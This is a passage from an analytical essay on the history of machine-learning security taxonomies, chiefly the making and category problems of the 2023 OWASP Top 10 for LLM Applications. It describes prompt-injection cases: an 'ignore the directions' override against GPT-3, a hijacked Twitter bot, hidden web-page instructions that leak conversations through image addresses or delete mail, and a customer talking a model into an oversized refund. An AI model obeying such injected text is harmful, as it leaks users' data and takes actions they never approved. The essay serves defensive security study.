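A second group led by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar at Microsoft interviewed 28 organizations about how they protected their machine learning (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked suitable tools to secure their systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, and Microsoft repeated that version.) One analyst worried mainly about malware and spearphishing (fraudulent email written for a particular victim) and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

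The interviewers then asked which attack would hurt the organization most, using a list that matches the 11 intentional failures of 2019. Poisoning got 10 votes, model stealing got 6, and adversarial examples, the usual subject of research papers, got 2. Nobody chose reprogramming, supply chain attacks or exploits of software dependencies. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter until users corrupted it.

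These votes are weak evidence about attackers. The sample left out startups, and 22 of the organizations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. The published votes also add up to 29, one more than the number of organizations. Above all, most respondents knew little about the attacks they were ranking. The interviews are better evidence of what defenders lacked, such as a shared record of attacks.

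Kumar and colleagues proposed to build such a record by extending MITRE's ATT&CK, a searchable catalog of the techniques that attackers use against ordinary computer systems. Eight months later, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE had made with 11 other organizations, including IBM, Bosch and the University of Toronto. They based the matrix on ATT&CK, which more than 80 percent of companies in one survey already used, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. It was meant for security analysts, who could use it to plan their monitoring and rehearse attacks on their own systems. The matrix became MITRE ATLAS, which now has an entry for prompt injection.

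At the launch, Microsoft quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that, through 2022, 30 percent of all cyberattacks on AI would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial samples.

### What attackers did in 2022

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers usually compute the alteration from the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. The attacker can then change the parts that affect the output most, but normally needs access to the model's internals or a good copy of the model.

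At a research seminar in July 2022, some participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) set out to check this remark, starting with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports that August. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

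Next the researchers obtained the logs of a commercial program that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the program had given uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 screenshots before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the rest were hard to classify only because they looked unlike the program's training data, for instance when a company had a new logo.

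The 100 suspicious pages relied on simple tricks. Twenty-three had a blurred logo, 20 a cropped one, and 16 left out the company's name. Some used several tricks at once. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and nothing suggested that these attackers had used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not be certain, since only the attacker knows how a page was made. Their sample also contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would miss any attack good enough to make the detector confidently accept a page.

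They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Research papers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs, and by that measure the winners did best. But the two winners took 42 days, while the person in third place finished alone in 12, so a criminal who pays for labor might prefer the third-place approach.

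Models in real products are also harder to reach than models in experiments. To post spam on Facebook, an attacker had to get past checks for automated behavior, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before a model judged the content. A blocked spammer could not tell which layer had blocked the post. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defenses at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20 percent of these papers included experiments on real systems, and 63 percent used images.

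Even the terms for what an attacker knows varied in meaning. Some of the 88 papers use "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data. Another uses it for an attacker who knows the model but not the data, which a further paper calls "gray-box". Apruzzese and colleagues recommended dropping the "box" terms and stating what the attacker knows about each component of the system.

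### An attack in ordinary English

A month after that search of the incident database, Riley Goodside posted examples of a much simpler attack. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had instructions to translate a text from English to French. The text included an instruction to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!" instead, and GPT-3 did. It did the same after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

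The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection on September 12, 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the name from SQL injection because products built on GPT-3 likewise joined the developer's instructions to whatever a user typed. The security company Preamble had found the flaw earlier, and its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report to OpenAI to May 3.

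Willison hoped that OpenAI would accept instructions and data as separate parameters, the remedy that works for databases. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he admitted that he had no reliable defense. By April 2023 he thought separate parameters would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with existing language model designs.

People needed no technical training to use the attack. That September, a recruitment startup ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as a hijacking by prompt injection. The attackers typed their requests in public, without computing gradients or corrupting training data.

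The older schemes did not fit this attack well. On Barreno's axes it is exploratory, since it leaves the training alone, but the bot was not a detector that let an intrusion pass. Microsoft's "reprogramming" fits the bot better, since users gave it a new task through crafted queries. It fits the mail theft less well, because there the query comes from the victim and the attacker only writes a web page. A defender also needs to know which tools the assistant can call and whose mail it can read, which a category of attacks on models does not cover. As late as 2025, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu found in *Securing AI Systems* that academic surveys mostly covered either predictive or generative models in isolation, and left out weaknesses of the whole system.

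In February 2023, five months after Willison's post, Greshake and colleagues extended the attack to that larger system in their paper on indirect prompt injection. They argued that a language model inside an application no longer had controlled inputs and outputs, so an attacker could affect users remotely. They demonstrated this on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's new search assistant.

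## The first list for language model applications, 2023

In the spring of 2023, shortly after the first paper on indirect prompt injection, Steve Wilson began researching the security of language models. Wilson was chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in software. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his later book, he recalls finding plenty of research on securing AI in general but little organized work on LLMs. He collected papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarize them. Eventually he gave ChatGPT a few examples from OWASP's web list and asked it to draft a top ten for LLMs in a similar format.

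Wilson thought the result looked interesting and sent it to Jeff Williams, who had written the first web list and was now Contrast's chief technology officer. Wilson wanted to know whether the list looked novel and worth pursuing, but he did not tell Williams that it was mostly machine-generated. Williams encouraged him.

In June 2023, Wilson told the story without mentioning ChatGPT. In The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, he says that he did a lot of research and wrote the list "just for fun", and that Williams found it "better than what anybody starts with". That August, Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reported that he had worked on the draft alone over one weekend. These accounts don't contradict the book, but anyone who heard only them would have assumed that Wilson wrote the entries himself.

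The draft resembled the OWASP lists it was modeled on. ReversingLabs noticed that data leakage, server-side request forgery and insufficient access controls were similar to items on OWASP's lists for web applications and for APIs, the interfaces programs use to call one another. The 2021 web list, then current, had categories for the last two. ChatGPT may have copied the examples it was given, but a person given the same assignment might have done the same. Wilson said in June that the draft read like an OWASP Top 10 until you realized how much some of its entries depended on human factors.

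One entry on the list was overreliance on LLM-generated text without human oversight. Within two months, several hundred people had signed up to work on the list.

### From the first draft to version 1.1

OWASP opened a code repository for the project on May 16, 2023. A week later, OWASP (2023) announced that its board had approved the project and invited anyone interested to a call on May 31. Wilson had expected 10 or 15 people in the world to care. About 170 joined the call, and a week later the working group had 260 members. The group agreed on an eight-week schedule because Wilson thought the technology would be entirely different after a year of drafting.

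OWASP (2023) published version 0.5 on July 1, when the group had more than 370 members. Version 0.9, a release candidate, followed later that month. Version 1.0 is dated August 1 (OWASP, 2023), just under nine weeks after the call. Version 1.1 came out on October 16.

By then OWASP was crediting "nearly 500 experts", of whom just over 125 had actively contributed. The larger figure is a poor measure of expertise, since Wilson had told podcast listeners in June that they could join and "just hang out and lurk". Chris Romeo, the podcast's host, praised the project for gathering top experts, but he also told ReversingLabs that security people had no substantial training in AI and that everyone was trying to figure it out at the same time.

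According to the introduction to version 1.1, the group's members brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats, and reduced these to ten through several rounds of voting. (Infosecurity Magazine puts the number of proposals at over 45.) Sub-teams examined each entry, and the public could comment. The introduction does not give vote totals or list the rejected proposals.

Votes also decided the order, with "a lot of spreadsheets", Wilson says in The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, recorded after version 1.0. He says prompt injection came first because it was the most exploitable problem at the time. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, gave Infosecurity Magazine a different reason, which was that developers face prompt injection whatever model they use and however they use it. Insecure plugins rank lower, he said, because they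 affect only applications with plugins.

Severity and exposure can conflict as ranking criteria. Wilson called plugins a "dramatic escalation" in the damage an attacker could do, which would be a reason to rank them higher than seventh. For the 2017 web list, OWASP published the scores from which it calculated each risk. The LLM group's vote combined members' opinions about severity and exposure, but nobody had to say how much each counted.

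### What became of the first ten entries

OWASP (2023) called the first draft a "straw man" and reported that version 0.5 kept half of its entries and replaced the other half with new ones. This table shows the entries and their ranks through the summer.

| First draft, May | Version 0.5, July 1 | Version 1.0, August 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injections | 1. Prompt Injections | 1. Prompt Injection |
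| 2. Data leakage | 7. Data Leakage | 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 3. Inadequate sandboxing | No entry; a precaution under Training Data Poisoning | No entry |
| 4. Unauthorized code execution | No entry; a possible result of several others | No entry |
| 5. Server-side request forgery | No entry; a possible result of Insecure Output Handling | No entry |
| 6. Overreliance on LLM-generated content | 9. Overreliance | 9. Overreliance |
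| 7. Inadequate AI alignment | No entry | No entry |
| 8. Insufficient access controls | Probably 6. Permission Issues | Part of 7. Insecure Plugin Design |
| 9. Improper error handling | No entry | No entry |
| 10. Training data poisoning | 3. Training Data Poisoning | 3. Training Data Poisoning |
| Absent | 2. Insecure Output Handling | 2. Insecure Output Handling |
| Absent | 4. Denial of Service | 4. Model Denial of Service |
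| Absent | 5. Supply Chain | 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Absent | 8. Excessive Agency | 8. Excessive Agency |
| Absent | 10. Insecure Plugins | 7. Insecure Plugin Design |
| Absent | Narrowly missed the list | 10. Model Theft |

Only four entries from the first draft are easy to recognize in version 0.5. If half of the draft's entries survived, the fifth is presumably insufficient access controls, since Permission Issues covers much the same subject, but OWASP did not say so.

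The best-documented change concerns unauthorized code execution. Gavin Klondike, a security consultant who wrote the first two entries with a few others, illustrated it on the podcast with a flaw in LangChain, a library for building LLM applications. LangChain passed a model's output directly to a Python interpreter. A user could ask the model for a line of Python containing a system command, and the application would run it. Klondike recalled a lot of discussion about the root of the problem, which he attributed to a missing trust boundary, a point where a program should check data before passing it to a more trusted part of the system. Developers had treated the model as part of their own software instead of checking its output as they would any user's input.

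The resulting entry was Insecure Output Handling, which covers applications that don't check model output. Version 0.5 lists code execution and server-side request forgery among the possible consequences. Nobody gave a separate reason for dropping request forgery as its own entry, and Insecure Plugins also covers it without naming it. In OWASP's example, a weather plugin accepts a full URL from the model. A malicious user gets the model to supply the URL of a site the user controls, so the plugin contacts that site, reveals its own network address, and brings back whatever text the user has put there.

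OWASP removed inadequate sandboxing, the failure to isolate a model from systems it should not reach, without a recorded reason, and some references to it remained. Version 0.5 advises developers who worry about poisoned training data to ensure sufficient sandboxing and refers them to "LLM03:2023 - Inadequate Sandboxing". That version has no such entry. Its LLM03 is Training Data Poisoning, the same entry that contains the reference. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services cited version 0.5 in an advisory in July 2023, before the list was final. In October, the summary page of version 1.1 still linked to the old descriptions of inadequate sandboxing, improper error handling, insufficient access control and data leakage.

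Improper error handling lost its entry, and little of it remained beyond a mention of "errors" among the causes of leaks in version 0.5. It had overlapped with data leakage from the start, since the first draft said that it could expose sensitive information. This overlap may be why voters did not want a separate entry, but that is a guess.

Inadequate AI alignment, meaning that a model's objectives and behavior do not match its intended use, is harder to trace. Wilson said in June that the group was arguing about what counts as a vulnerability, and that he had begun to speak of "AI safety" more than "AI security". Alignment is an obvious candidate for such an argument. But overreliance, which Chris Hughes of the security firm Aquia described as not necessarily a direct technical vulnerability, stayed on the list, so a narrower idea of security cannot fully explain why alignment did not.

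Some of the same problems reappeared under Excessive Agency, a term that Wilson thought might not have existed before the list. In version 0.5, the entry covers unwanted actions by a model regardless of the cause, including hallucination (a model's invention of false information), prompt injection and badly written instructions. Voters did not need to agree on whether a model had the wrong objectives, because the entry is about what the developer has allowed it to do. One of OWASP's examples is a customer service model with access to a payment system. Its instructions limit refunds to one month's fees, but a customer persuades it to refund 100 years' worth. The solution is to enforce the limit in the refund software, where the customer's messages to the model cannot change it. The entry was still "hotly debated", according to Wilson. Some members said it was not a security problem, and others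 thought it was the biggest one on the list.

OpenAI released its official plugin system while the group was working, and Insecure Plugins quickly made the list because, Wilson said, "we saw real world exploits". The first draft did not include the entry, but might well have if it had been written a few months later.

Version 0.5 had a second entry about plugins, Permission Issues. One of its scenarios is almost the same as the theft of bank mail through a hidden instruction. OWASP proposed tracking the source of all text in the prompt and giving each plugin call only the authority of the least trusted source. If the prompt included a stranger's web page, the assistant could do no more with the mailbox than the stranger could. That would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent the assistant from mailing a colleague an honest summary of the page.

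For version 0.9, OWASP (2023) merged two entries and added one that had "just missed" version 0.5. It did not name them, but judging from the two lists, it almost certainly combined Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins into Insecure Plugin Design, which covers unsafe inputs and weak access control, and added Model Theft. Wilson later called the combined entry "kind of a catch all for things related to plugins".

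Model Theft covers copying a model's files and cloning its behavior through many queries. Wilson worried that a company could spend heavily on a model for medical diagnosis and then lose its business to a clone made for a hundredth of the price. Older lists of attacks on machine learning already included model theft, so its late addition is a little surprising.

The list's makers gave practical reasons for the remaining new entries. Klondike said that companies were running models on a single rented server without planning for overload, and that an attacker could keep it busy by sending one-sentence requests for long essays in quick succession. For the supply chain entry, Wilson pointed to attackers who had obtained the account keys of well-known organizations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and uploaded tampered models. Klondike added that a common file format for models could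 run an attacker's code on the computer of anyone who loaded the file. He expected the supply chain entry to rise to second or third place in the next edition.

Klondike also explained why the group, after debating the name, changed Data Leakage to Sensitive Information Disclosure. A model may repeat private training data, fetch another customer's records, or reveal a secret from its instructions. Klondike favored the new name because all of these disclose sensitive information.

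The advice changed along with the headings. In version 0.5, OWASP told developers to filter out malicious prompts with "robust input validation". Wilson had hoped that members with years of AI security experience would know a reliable defense against prompt injection, but found that they did not. By version 0.9, OWASP had removed the recommendation to filter from the entry. It now stated that there was no fully reliable way to prevent the attack within the model, and put more weight on limited privileges and user approval.

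Version 1.1 kept the same ten entries. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) lists streamlined definitions and clearer differences between related risks among the changes, and reports that the group dealt with 35 suggestions. Insecure Output Handling had needed a clearer definition, because as late as version 0.9 OWASP defined it as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability", which made the second entry a subset of the first. That phrase is gone in version 1.1, and a new sentence distinguishes the entry, which concerns checks on output before it reaches other components, from Overreliance, which concerns too much trust in the output's accuracy.

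OWASP also added a diagram, missing from the first draft, of an LLM application with the ten risks marked on it. In Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM update bridges the gap* (2023), Romeo said this was the most significant change because readers would find it harder to see how the risks fit together without it.

### What the makers had to go on

When OWASP announced the project in May, it gave newcomers a reading list of twelve items, mostly blog posts and press articles about jailbreaks, poisoned data and prompt injection. The references in version 0.5 are better but uneven. Prompt Injections has nine, including the paper by Kai Greshake, who contributed to the list, and his colleagues. Supply Chain cites the 2019 list of failures from Microsoft and Harvard, as well as material from MITRE ATLAS. Excessive Agency and Insecure Plugins, two of the new entries, have no references.

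Some of the risks were already more than theoretical when the project first made the list, although Wilson told ReversingLabs in 2026 that they had been purely theoretical. The LangChain flaw had a public vulnerability number. Klondike described a plugin that let an attacker make a user's private code repositories public, and another attack in which a web page got ChatGPT to delete the user's mail through Zapier, a service that connects applications. Zapier responded by adding a confirmation button for such actions. Lawyers in a case involving an airline had been fined for a brief full of court decisions that a chatbot had invented. OWASP's example for the supply chain entry was a recent breach at OpenAI caused by a vulnerable third-party package.

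Several of these cases were demonstrations by researchers, and the breach at OpenAI came through an ordinary software flaw. More importantly, a handful of cases could persuade a voter that insecure plugins were a real danger, but could not show whether insecure plugins caused more harm than poisoned training data, or whether either should rank above model theft.

Wilson knew the evidence was thin. In June 2023 he told ReversingLabs that he expected later versions to include more data from real breaches and vulnerabilities, as other OWASP lists did. His own company was also waiting for the list, because developers of security tools needed to know which flaws to look for. "Right now it's a research problem, not a product development problem", he said on the podcast that month.

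## How the 2023 list mixes attacks, weaknesses, missing controls and harms

The ten names OWASP's volunteers chose in summer 2023 refer to several kinds of things. For example, prompt injection is something an attacker does, while overreliance is something users do. The table gives the most natural reading of each name and the best alternative.

| Entry in versions 1.0 and 1.1 | Most natural reading | Best alternative |
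|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | Attack technique | Weakness in the model |
| 2. Insecure Output Handling | Weakness, in the form of a missing control | None |
| 3. Training Data Poisoning | Attack technique | Missing control on training data |
| 4. Model Denial of Service | Attack technique | Impact |
| 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Place where trouble enters | Weakness in a supplier's product |
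| 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Impact | Weakness in the model or its data |
| 7. Insecure Plugin Design | Weakness | Missing control |
| 8. Excessive Agency | Design practice | Weakness |
| 9. Overreliance | Human habit | Missing control, if nobody reviews the output |
| 10. Model Theft | Impact | Attack |

### The ten entries

Prompt Injection refers to both an attack and the weakness that makes it possible. In version 1.1, OWASP defines it as a vulnerability, but one that "occurs when an attacker manipulates a large language model", which describes an attack. The entry's five examples all describe attacks too. But OWASP also explains that injection is possible because language models do not keep instructions separate from outside data, and an assistant has this weakness even if nobody ever attacks it. Security people use "SQL injection" in the same two senses. The name fits the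 attack better, because injecting is an act, but a tester who reports having "found prompt injection" usually means that the application is vulnerable to it.

OWASP calls Training Data Poisoning an integrity attack, a term that Barreno and colleagues had used for attacks on machine learning in 2006. But the entry also covers cases that need no attacker. In one example, an unsuspecting user's confidential data gets into the training set and comes out in later answers. In another, a model is trained on data that nobody verified. Both cases share a missing control with deliberate poisoning, a check on what goes into the training data.

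"Denial of service" can mean either the attack or the outage, and Howard and Longstaff listed it among the results of attacks. Most of the scenarios under Model Denial of Service describe a technique, flooding a model with text close to or beyond its context window (the most text it can handle at once). But one is a real incident at Sourcegraph, a maker of software for programmers, in which an attacker used an administrator's leaked access token to change the limits on users' requests. The technique there was using a leaked credential, so only the possible outcome, a disrupted service, connects the case to this entry.

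Insecure Output Handling is the clearest weakness on the list. The developer passes a model's output to another component without enough checking, so the flaw in the code is a missing control. Insecure Plugin Design is also a weakness, because a reviewer could find any of its five examples by inspecting the plugin. In one example the plugin accepts raw SQL, and in another it treats everything from the model as if the user had written it.

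Insecure Output Handling and Insecure Plugin Design are hard to tell apart. In one scenario under Insecure Output Handling, a chat feature turns requests into SQL and runs it on a database without checking it, so a request to delete every table succeeds. If the developer had put the same code in a plugin, it would fall under Insecure Plugin Design. The same check is missing in both cases, and the heading depends on which component should have made it.

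Excessive Agency is a design practice because someone has to decide what an application is for before a reviewer can judge what is excessive. A mail client needs to send mail and a summarizer doesn't, so a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether a "send" function is too much. Excessive Agency can also reasonably be called a weakness, since MITRE's dictionary has long included improper privilege management, and an ordinary example of that is a plugin that can delete records when it only needs to read them.

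Overreliance is the entry furthest from a software flaw. In version 0.5, OWASP called it "a security vulnerability" and listed among its "common vulnerabilities" a model that writes a poem or story that makes no logical sense. Version 1.1 drops that definition and the poem example, and has a better argument for including overreliance on a security list. In its example, a model suggests a software package that does not exist, and a developer who trusts the suggestion installs a malicious package. This works only if someone has published malware under the invented name, so the developer's overreliance is one step in an attack. The supply chain entry also covers this case.

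Sensitive Information Disclosure is a harm with many causes. In one of the entry's scenarios, a user with no bad intentions sees another user's data. In the next, a user gets the same kind of data by crafting prompts that get past the filters. The entry includes one specific weakness, that models memorize parts of their training data, but this explains only some of the leaks.

Model Theft could be an attack or an impact, because "theft" can mean either the act or the resulting loss. The case for impact is that the acts have little in common. An outsider might break into a badly configured repository, an employee might leak the files, or a customer might send many queries and train a second model on the answers. OWASP notes that researchers have used this last method and that, in the context of their research, it "is not an attack". Whether the same steps belong in the entry therefore depends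 on who takes them and why.

Supply Chain Vulnerabilities groups risks by their source. The entry covers outdated packages, poisoned models from public repositories, and a supplier that changes its terms so that customers must opt out to keep their data from being used for training. The last case involves no break-in or faulty code. Poisoned data from a supplier fits both this entry and Training Data Poisoning, and almost any other entry could also cover a problem that comes from a supplier.

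### One word for different things

OWASP's vocabulary does not separate these kinds. The introduction to version 1.1 calls the same proposals both "vulnerabilities" and "threats", and the text with the diagram calls the entries areas of risk. Each entry also has a section titled "Common Examples of Vulnerability". These sections include permissions a plugin does not need (Excessive Agency), an insider who leaks the model (Model Theft), and a wrong answer that sounds authoritative (Overreliance). The Model Theft section also lists a safeguard, a central registry of models, which was probably meant for the list of preventive measures.

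OWASP did try to distinguish some of the entries. Insecure Output Handling was once defined as a type of prompt injection. Version 1.1 distinguishes it from Overreliance in one note and from Excessive Agency in another. A third note places plugins that a developer writes under Insecure Plugin Design and plugins from other companies under the supply chain entry. But the ten entries form 45 pairs, and the other 42, including Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure, have no such note.

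Excessive Agency and Insecure Output Handling also overlap. According to OWASP, the latter concerns "insufficient scrutiny of LLM outputs". One example of Excessive Agency is a plugin that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation, and the model's call to that plugin is also an output that nobody scrutinized. Conversely, in one scenario under Insecure Output Handling, a public chatbot's unchecked response causes a plugin to shut down for maintenance. The plugin has excessive functionality, because it includes administrative functions meant for a different, more privileged model.

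In version 0.5, OWASP acknowledged that two entries overlapped. It described a malicious ChatGPT plugin as a supply-chain vulnerability and added that the plugin entry also covered it.

### One scenario under several entries

Version 1.1 includes nearly the same scenario under two entries. Under Insecure Output Handling, a user asks a tool to summarize a web article. The page contains an instruction to collect sensitive content from the user's conversation, and the model encodes this content and sends it to the attacker's server. Under Prompt Injection, hidden text in a web page makes the model insert an image whose web address contains a summary of the conversation. When the user's browser requests the image, whoever runs the server receives the summary.

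Other entries fit as well.

| Entry | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Yes | Text on the page changed what the model did |
| Insecure Output Handling | Yes | Nothing checked the output before it left the application |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Yes | A stranger has the private conversation |
| Excessive Agency | If the model can contact outside servers through a tool | A summarizer does not need to send data to arbitrary addresses |
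| Insecure Plugin Design | If a plugin sends the data | The plugin accepts any address from the model |
| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | If another company wrote the plugin | The flaw came with the supplier's product |
| Overreliance | Barely | The user trusted the tool, but the summary may be perfectly accurate |
| Training Data Poisoning, Model Denial of Service, Model Theft | No | The attacker did not touch the training data, the service or the model's files |

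Three entries fit no matter how the developer built the tool, and three more may fit depending on the design. This overlap is a problem for anyone who wants to count incidents, but not for a reader who only wants to understand the danger.

Suppose a company records 20 incidents in a year. In 12, a web page leaked a conversation through an image address. In five, a customer saw another customer's data without trying to. In the other three, a hidden instruction made an assistant delete mail. The number of incidents in each category depends on whether the company files them by attack, weakness, missing control or harm.

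| Filing rule | Prompt Injection | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By technique | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| By harm | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| By repair | 0 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Under every entry that clearly fits | 15 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 47 |

The company has no choice about some of these placements. The five accidental leaks involve no attack technique, so they stay under disclosure even when the company files by technique. The list has no entry for deleted data, so the three deletions go under Excessive Agency when the company files by harm. Still, each of the three single-filing rules puts a different entry first, and all three rankings are correct.

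The 2023 ranking came from votes, which have a similar problem. A member who feared leaks through hidden instructions could support any of three entries. If members with that fear all chose the same entry, it would rise, but if they split, each of the three might rank too low. Without vote totals, readers can't tell which happened. It is also strange to rank prompt injection against sensitive information disclosure, because the first is an attack and the second is a harm it can cause.

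The choice of heading also affects which fix a reader finds, because each entry has its own advice. Under Prompt Injection, OWASP recommends limiting privileges, requiring user approval for sensitive actions, and marking untrusted text. Under Insecure Output Handling, it recommends treating the model like any other user and encoding its output so that a browser does not act on it. Either set of measures could help with the summarizer, and the second deals directly with the image. A privacy officer who looked up the entry that matches the harm, Sensitive Information Disclosure, would find advice mostly about keeping private data out of the training set, which would not protect a conversation that leaked while the user was having it.

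### Early attempts to regroup the entries

Readers began to rearrange the list before it was finished. Trend Micro's *Top 10 AI Security Risks According to OWASP*, which the security company based on version 0.5, sorts the entries into three groups:

- access risks: insecure plugins, insecure output handling, permission issues and excessive agency
- data risks: training data poisoning, supply chain, prompt injection and denial of service
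- reputational and business risks: overreliance

Trend Micro's groups cover only nine entries. The missing one is Data Leakage, which one would expect to find under data risks. The groups are also of different kinds, since access is something an attacker gains, data is something a company owns, and damage to a reputation is a harm. Trend Micro places prompt injection with the data risks because it can expose private data, but one of its examples of an access risk is a mail assistant that sends spam, which in OWASP's version starts with a prompt injection.

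Klaus Haller, a security architect, made another attempt to group the entries more than a year later in *Securing AI* (2024). Haller classes prompt injection, poisoning, denial of service, disclosure and model theft as attacks on the model. A second group covers connections between the model and other systems, and includes insecure output handling, excessive agency, permission issues and insecure plugin design. Haller discusses the supply chain separately and calls overreliance "a pure business risk, not related to IT", which is hard to reconcile with the malicious package. The article has eleven entries because Haller combined two versions of the list. Permission Issues was no longer a separate entry after version 0.5, and two entries in the article are numbered 10.

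Despite these slips, the two schemes group the entries more similarly than their labels suggest. Trend Micro's access risks and Haller's connection problems are the same four entries, and both schemes put overreliance in its own group. All four concern what the surrounding application lets a model do, so the application's developer can fix them. Most of the other entries name attacks or losses. Two articles are limited evidence, but they suggest that readers could see that the entries were of different kinds, which the numbering from 1 to 10 concealed. Rich Harang, who had contributed to the 2023 list, later criticized its category boundaries, and in 2026 OWASP itself sorted entries into entry points, amplifiers and impacts.

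### The case for a loose list

The best defense of the mixture starts from the list's purpose. When version 1.0 came out, Paganini (2023) reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* that the project aimed to raise awareness and educate developers, designers, architects, managers and organizations. In Pivot Point Security's *You Should Probably Rethink How You're Using the OWASP Top 10* (2020), OWASP's director, Andrew van der Stock, similarly describes the older web list as giving beginners a "rough map" of the places where "you're most likely to get mugged".

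For that purpose, a name has to get people's attention, and different kinds of names do this for different people. An executive immediately understands Model Theft. If the list allowed only root causes, that entry would become something like "weak access control on model files" and "no limit on queries", and the executive might stop reading. Overlap can also be useful, because someone who reads only one of the three entries that fit the summarizer still learns that a web page can make an assistant leak a conversation.

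Consistency would also have been hard to achieve in 2023. To sort by root cause, the group would have had to agree on what the causes were when it had few incidents to learn from. Even OWASP's web list has overlapping categories, despite two decades of experience and a rule in favor of root causes.

Sociologists have studied how people work together without that kind of agreement. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, examined the early decades of a natural history museum at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a shipping and sugar fortune, founded it in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its director. Grinnell wanted to know how the environment limits where species live. Many collectors cared more about camping trips, their own hobby collections and preserving California's nature. Some trappers only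 wanted to be paid. They did not need to settle these differences, because the same dead bird could be a keepsake for a collector, a product for a trapper and a data point for Grinnell.

Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough for everyone to recognize as the same thing. Groups use them loosely when they work together and more precisely when they work alone. The state of California was a boundary object too. The collectors' maps showed campsites and trails inside its outline, while the biologists' maps showed shaded ecological zones inside the same outline. Another kind of boundary object is the "ideal type", a description vague enough to serve as a "'good enough' road map for all parties". That wording is close to van der Stock's phrase for the web Top 10.

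A developer may turn an entry like Excessive Agency into a list of permissions to remove, a tester may turn it into a series of attempts to make the assistant send mail, and a manager may use it to ask who has to approve a refund. They can all use the same label when the tester reports a problem and the manager pays for the repair, without deciding whether the entry names a weakness or a design practice.

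Star, who invented the concept of boundary objects, later complained in *This is Not a Boundary Object* that people had concentrated on flexible interpretation, which is only one of its three components. The others are the practical needs of the work and the movement between loose shared uses and precise local ones. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a university guide, summarizes Star's point that boundary objects arise when different groups have to collaborate. By this standard, the LLM list is a boundary object when a tester and a developer use it to exchange findings, but is merely vague if they only read it separately and take different things from it.

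### Classifications that work without one principle

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classifications that governments and professions use every day. They write that an ideal system has consistent principles, mutually exclusive categories, and complete coverage. They found no working system that met all three requirements and doubted that any could.

Bowker and Star's main example is the International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities around the world use to record illness and death. It uses at least four principles of classification, which are not mutually exclusive. Some critics therefore call it a nomenclature, an agreed set of names that need not follow any principle. Bowker and Star compare this with the street names of Paris, which commemorate battles, trees, politicians and intellectuals. The LLM Top 10 is easy to defend as a nomenclature,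 because its entries then need not all be the same kind of thing. Names such as "prompt injection" and "excessive agency" gave people a shared way to refer to things they had previously described differently.

Bowker and Star nevertheless count the disease list as a classification because people treat it as one, and what people treat as real has real consequences. They also argue that every category favors one point of view and silences another. The LLM list focuses mostly on attacks peculiar to language models. Under Sensitive Information Disclosure, OWASP explicitly assumes that the infrastructure is secure. Haller thinks criminals would often rather attack that infrastructure, because they can mine cryptocurrency with stolen computing power and blackmail victims with data from an open storage folder. A security team that planned its year around the ten entries could easily neglect both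 risks. Haller still considers the list "perfect for raising awareness", but would secure the ordinary systems first.

### Use as a checklist

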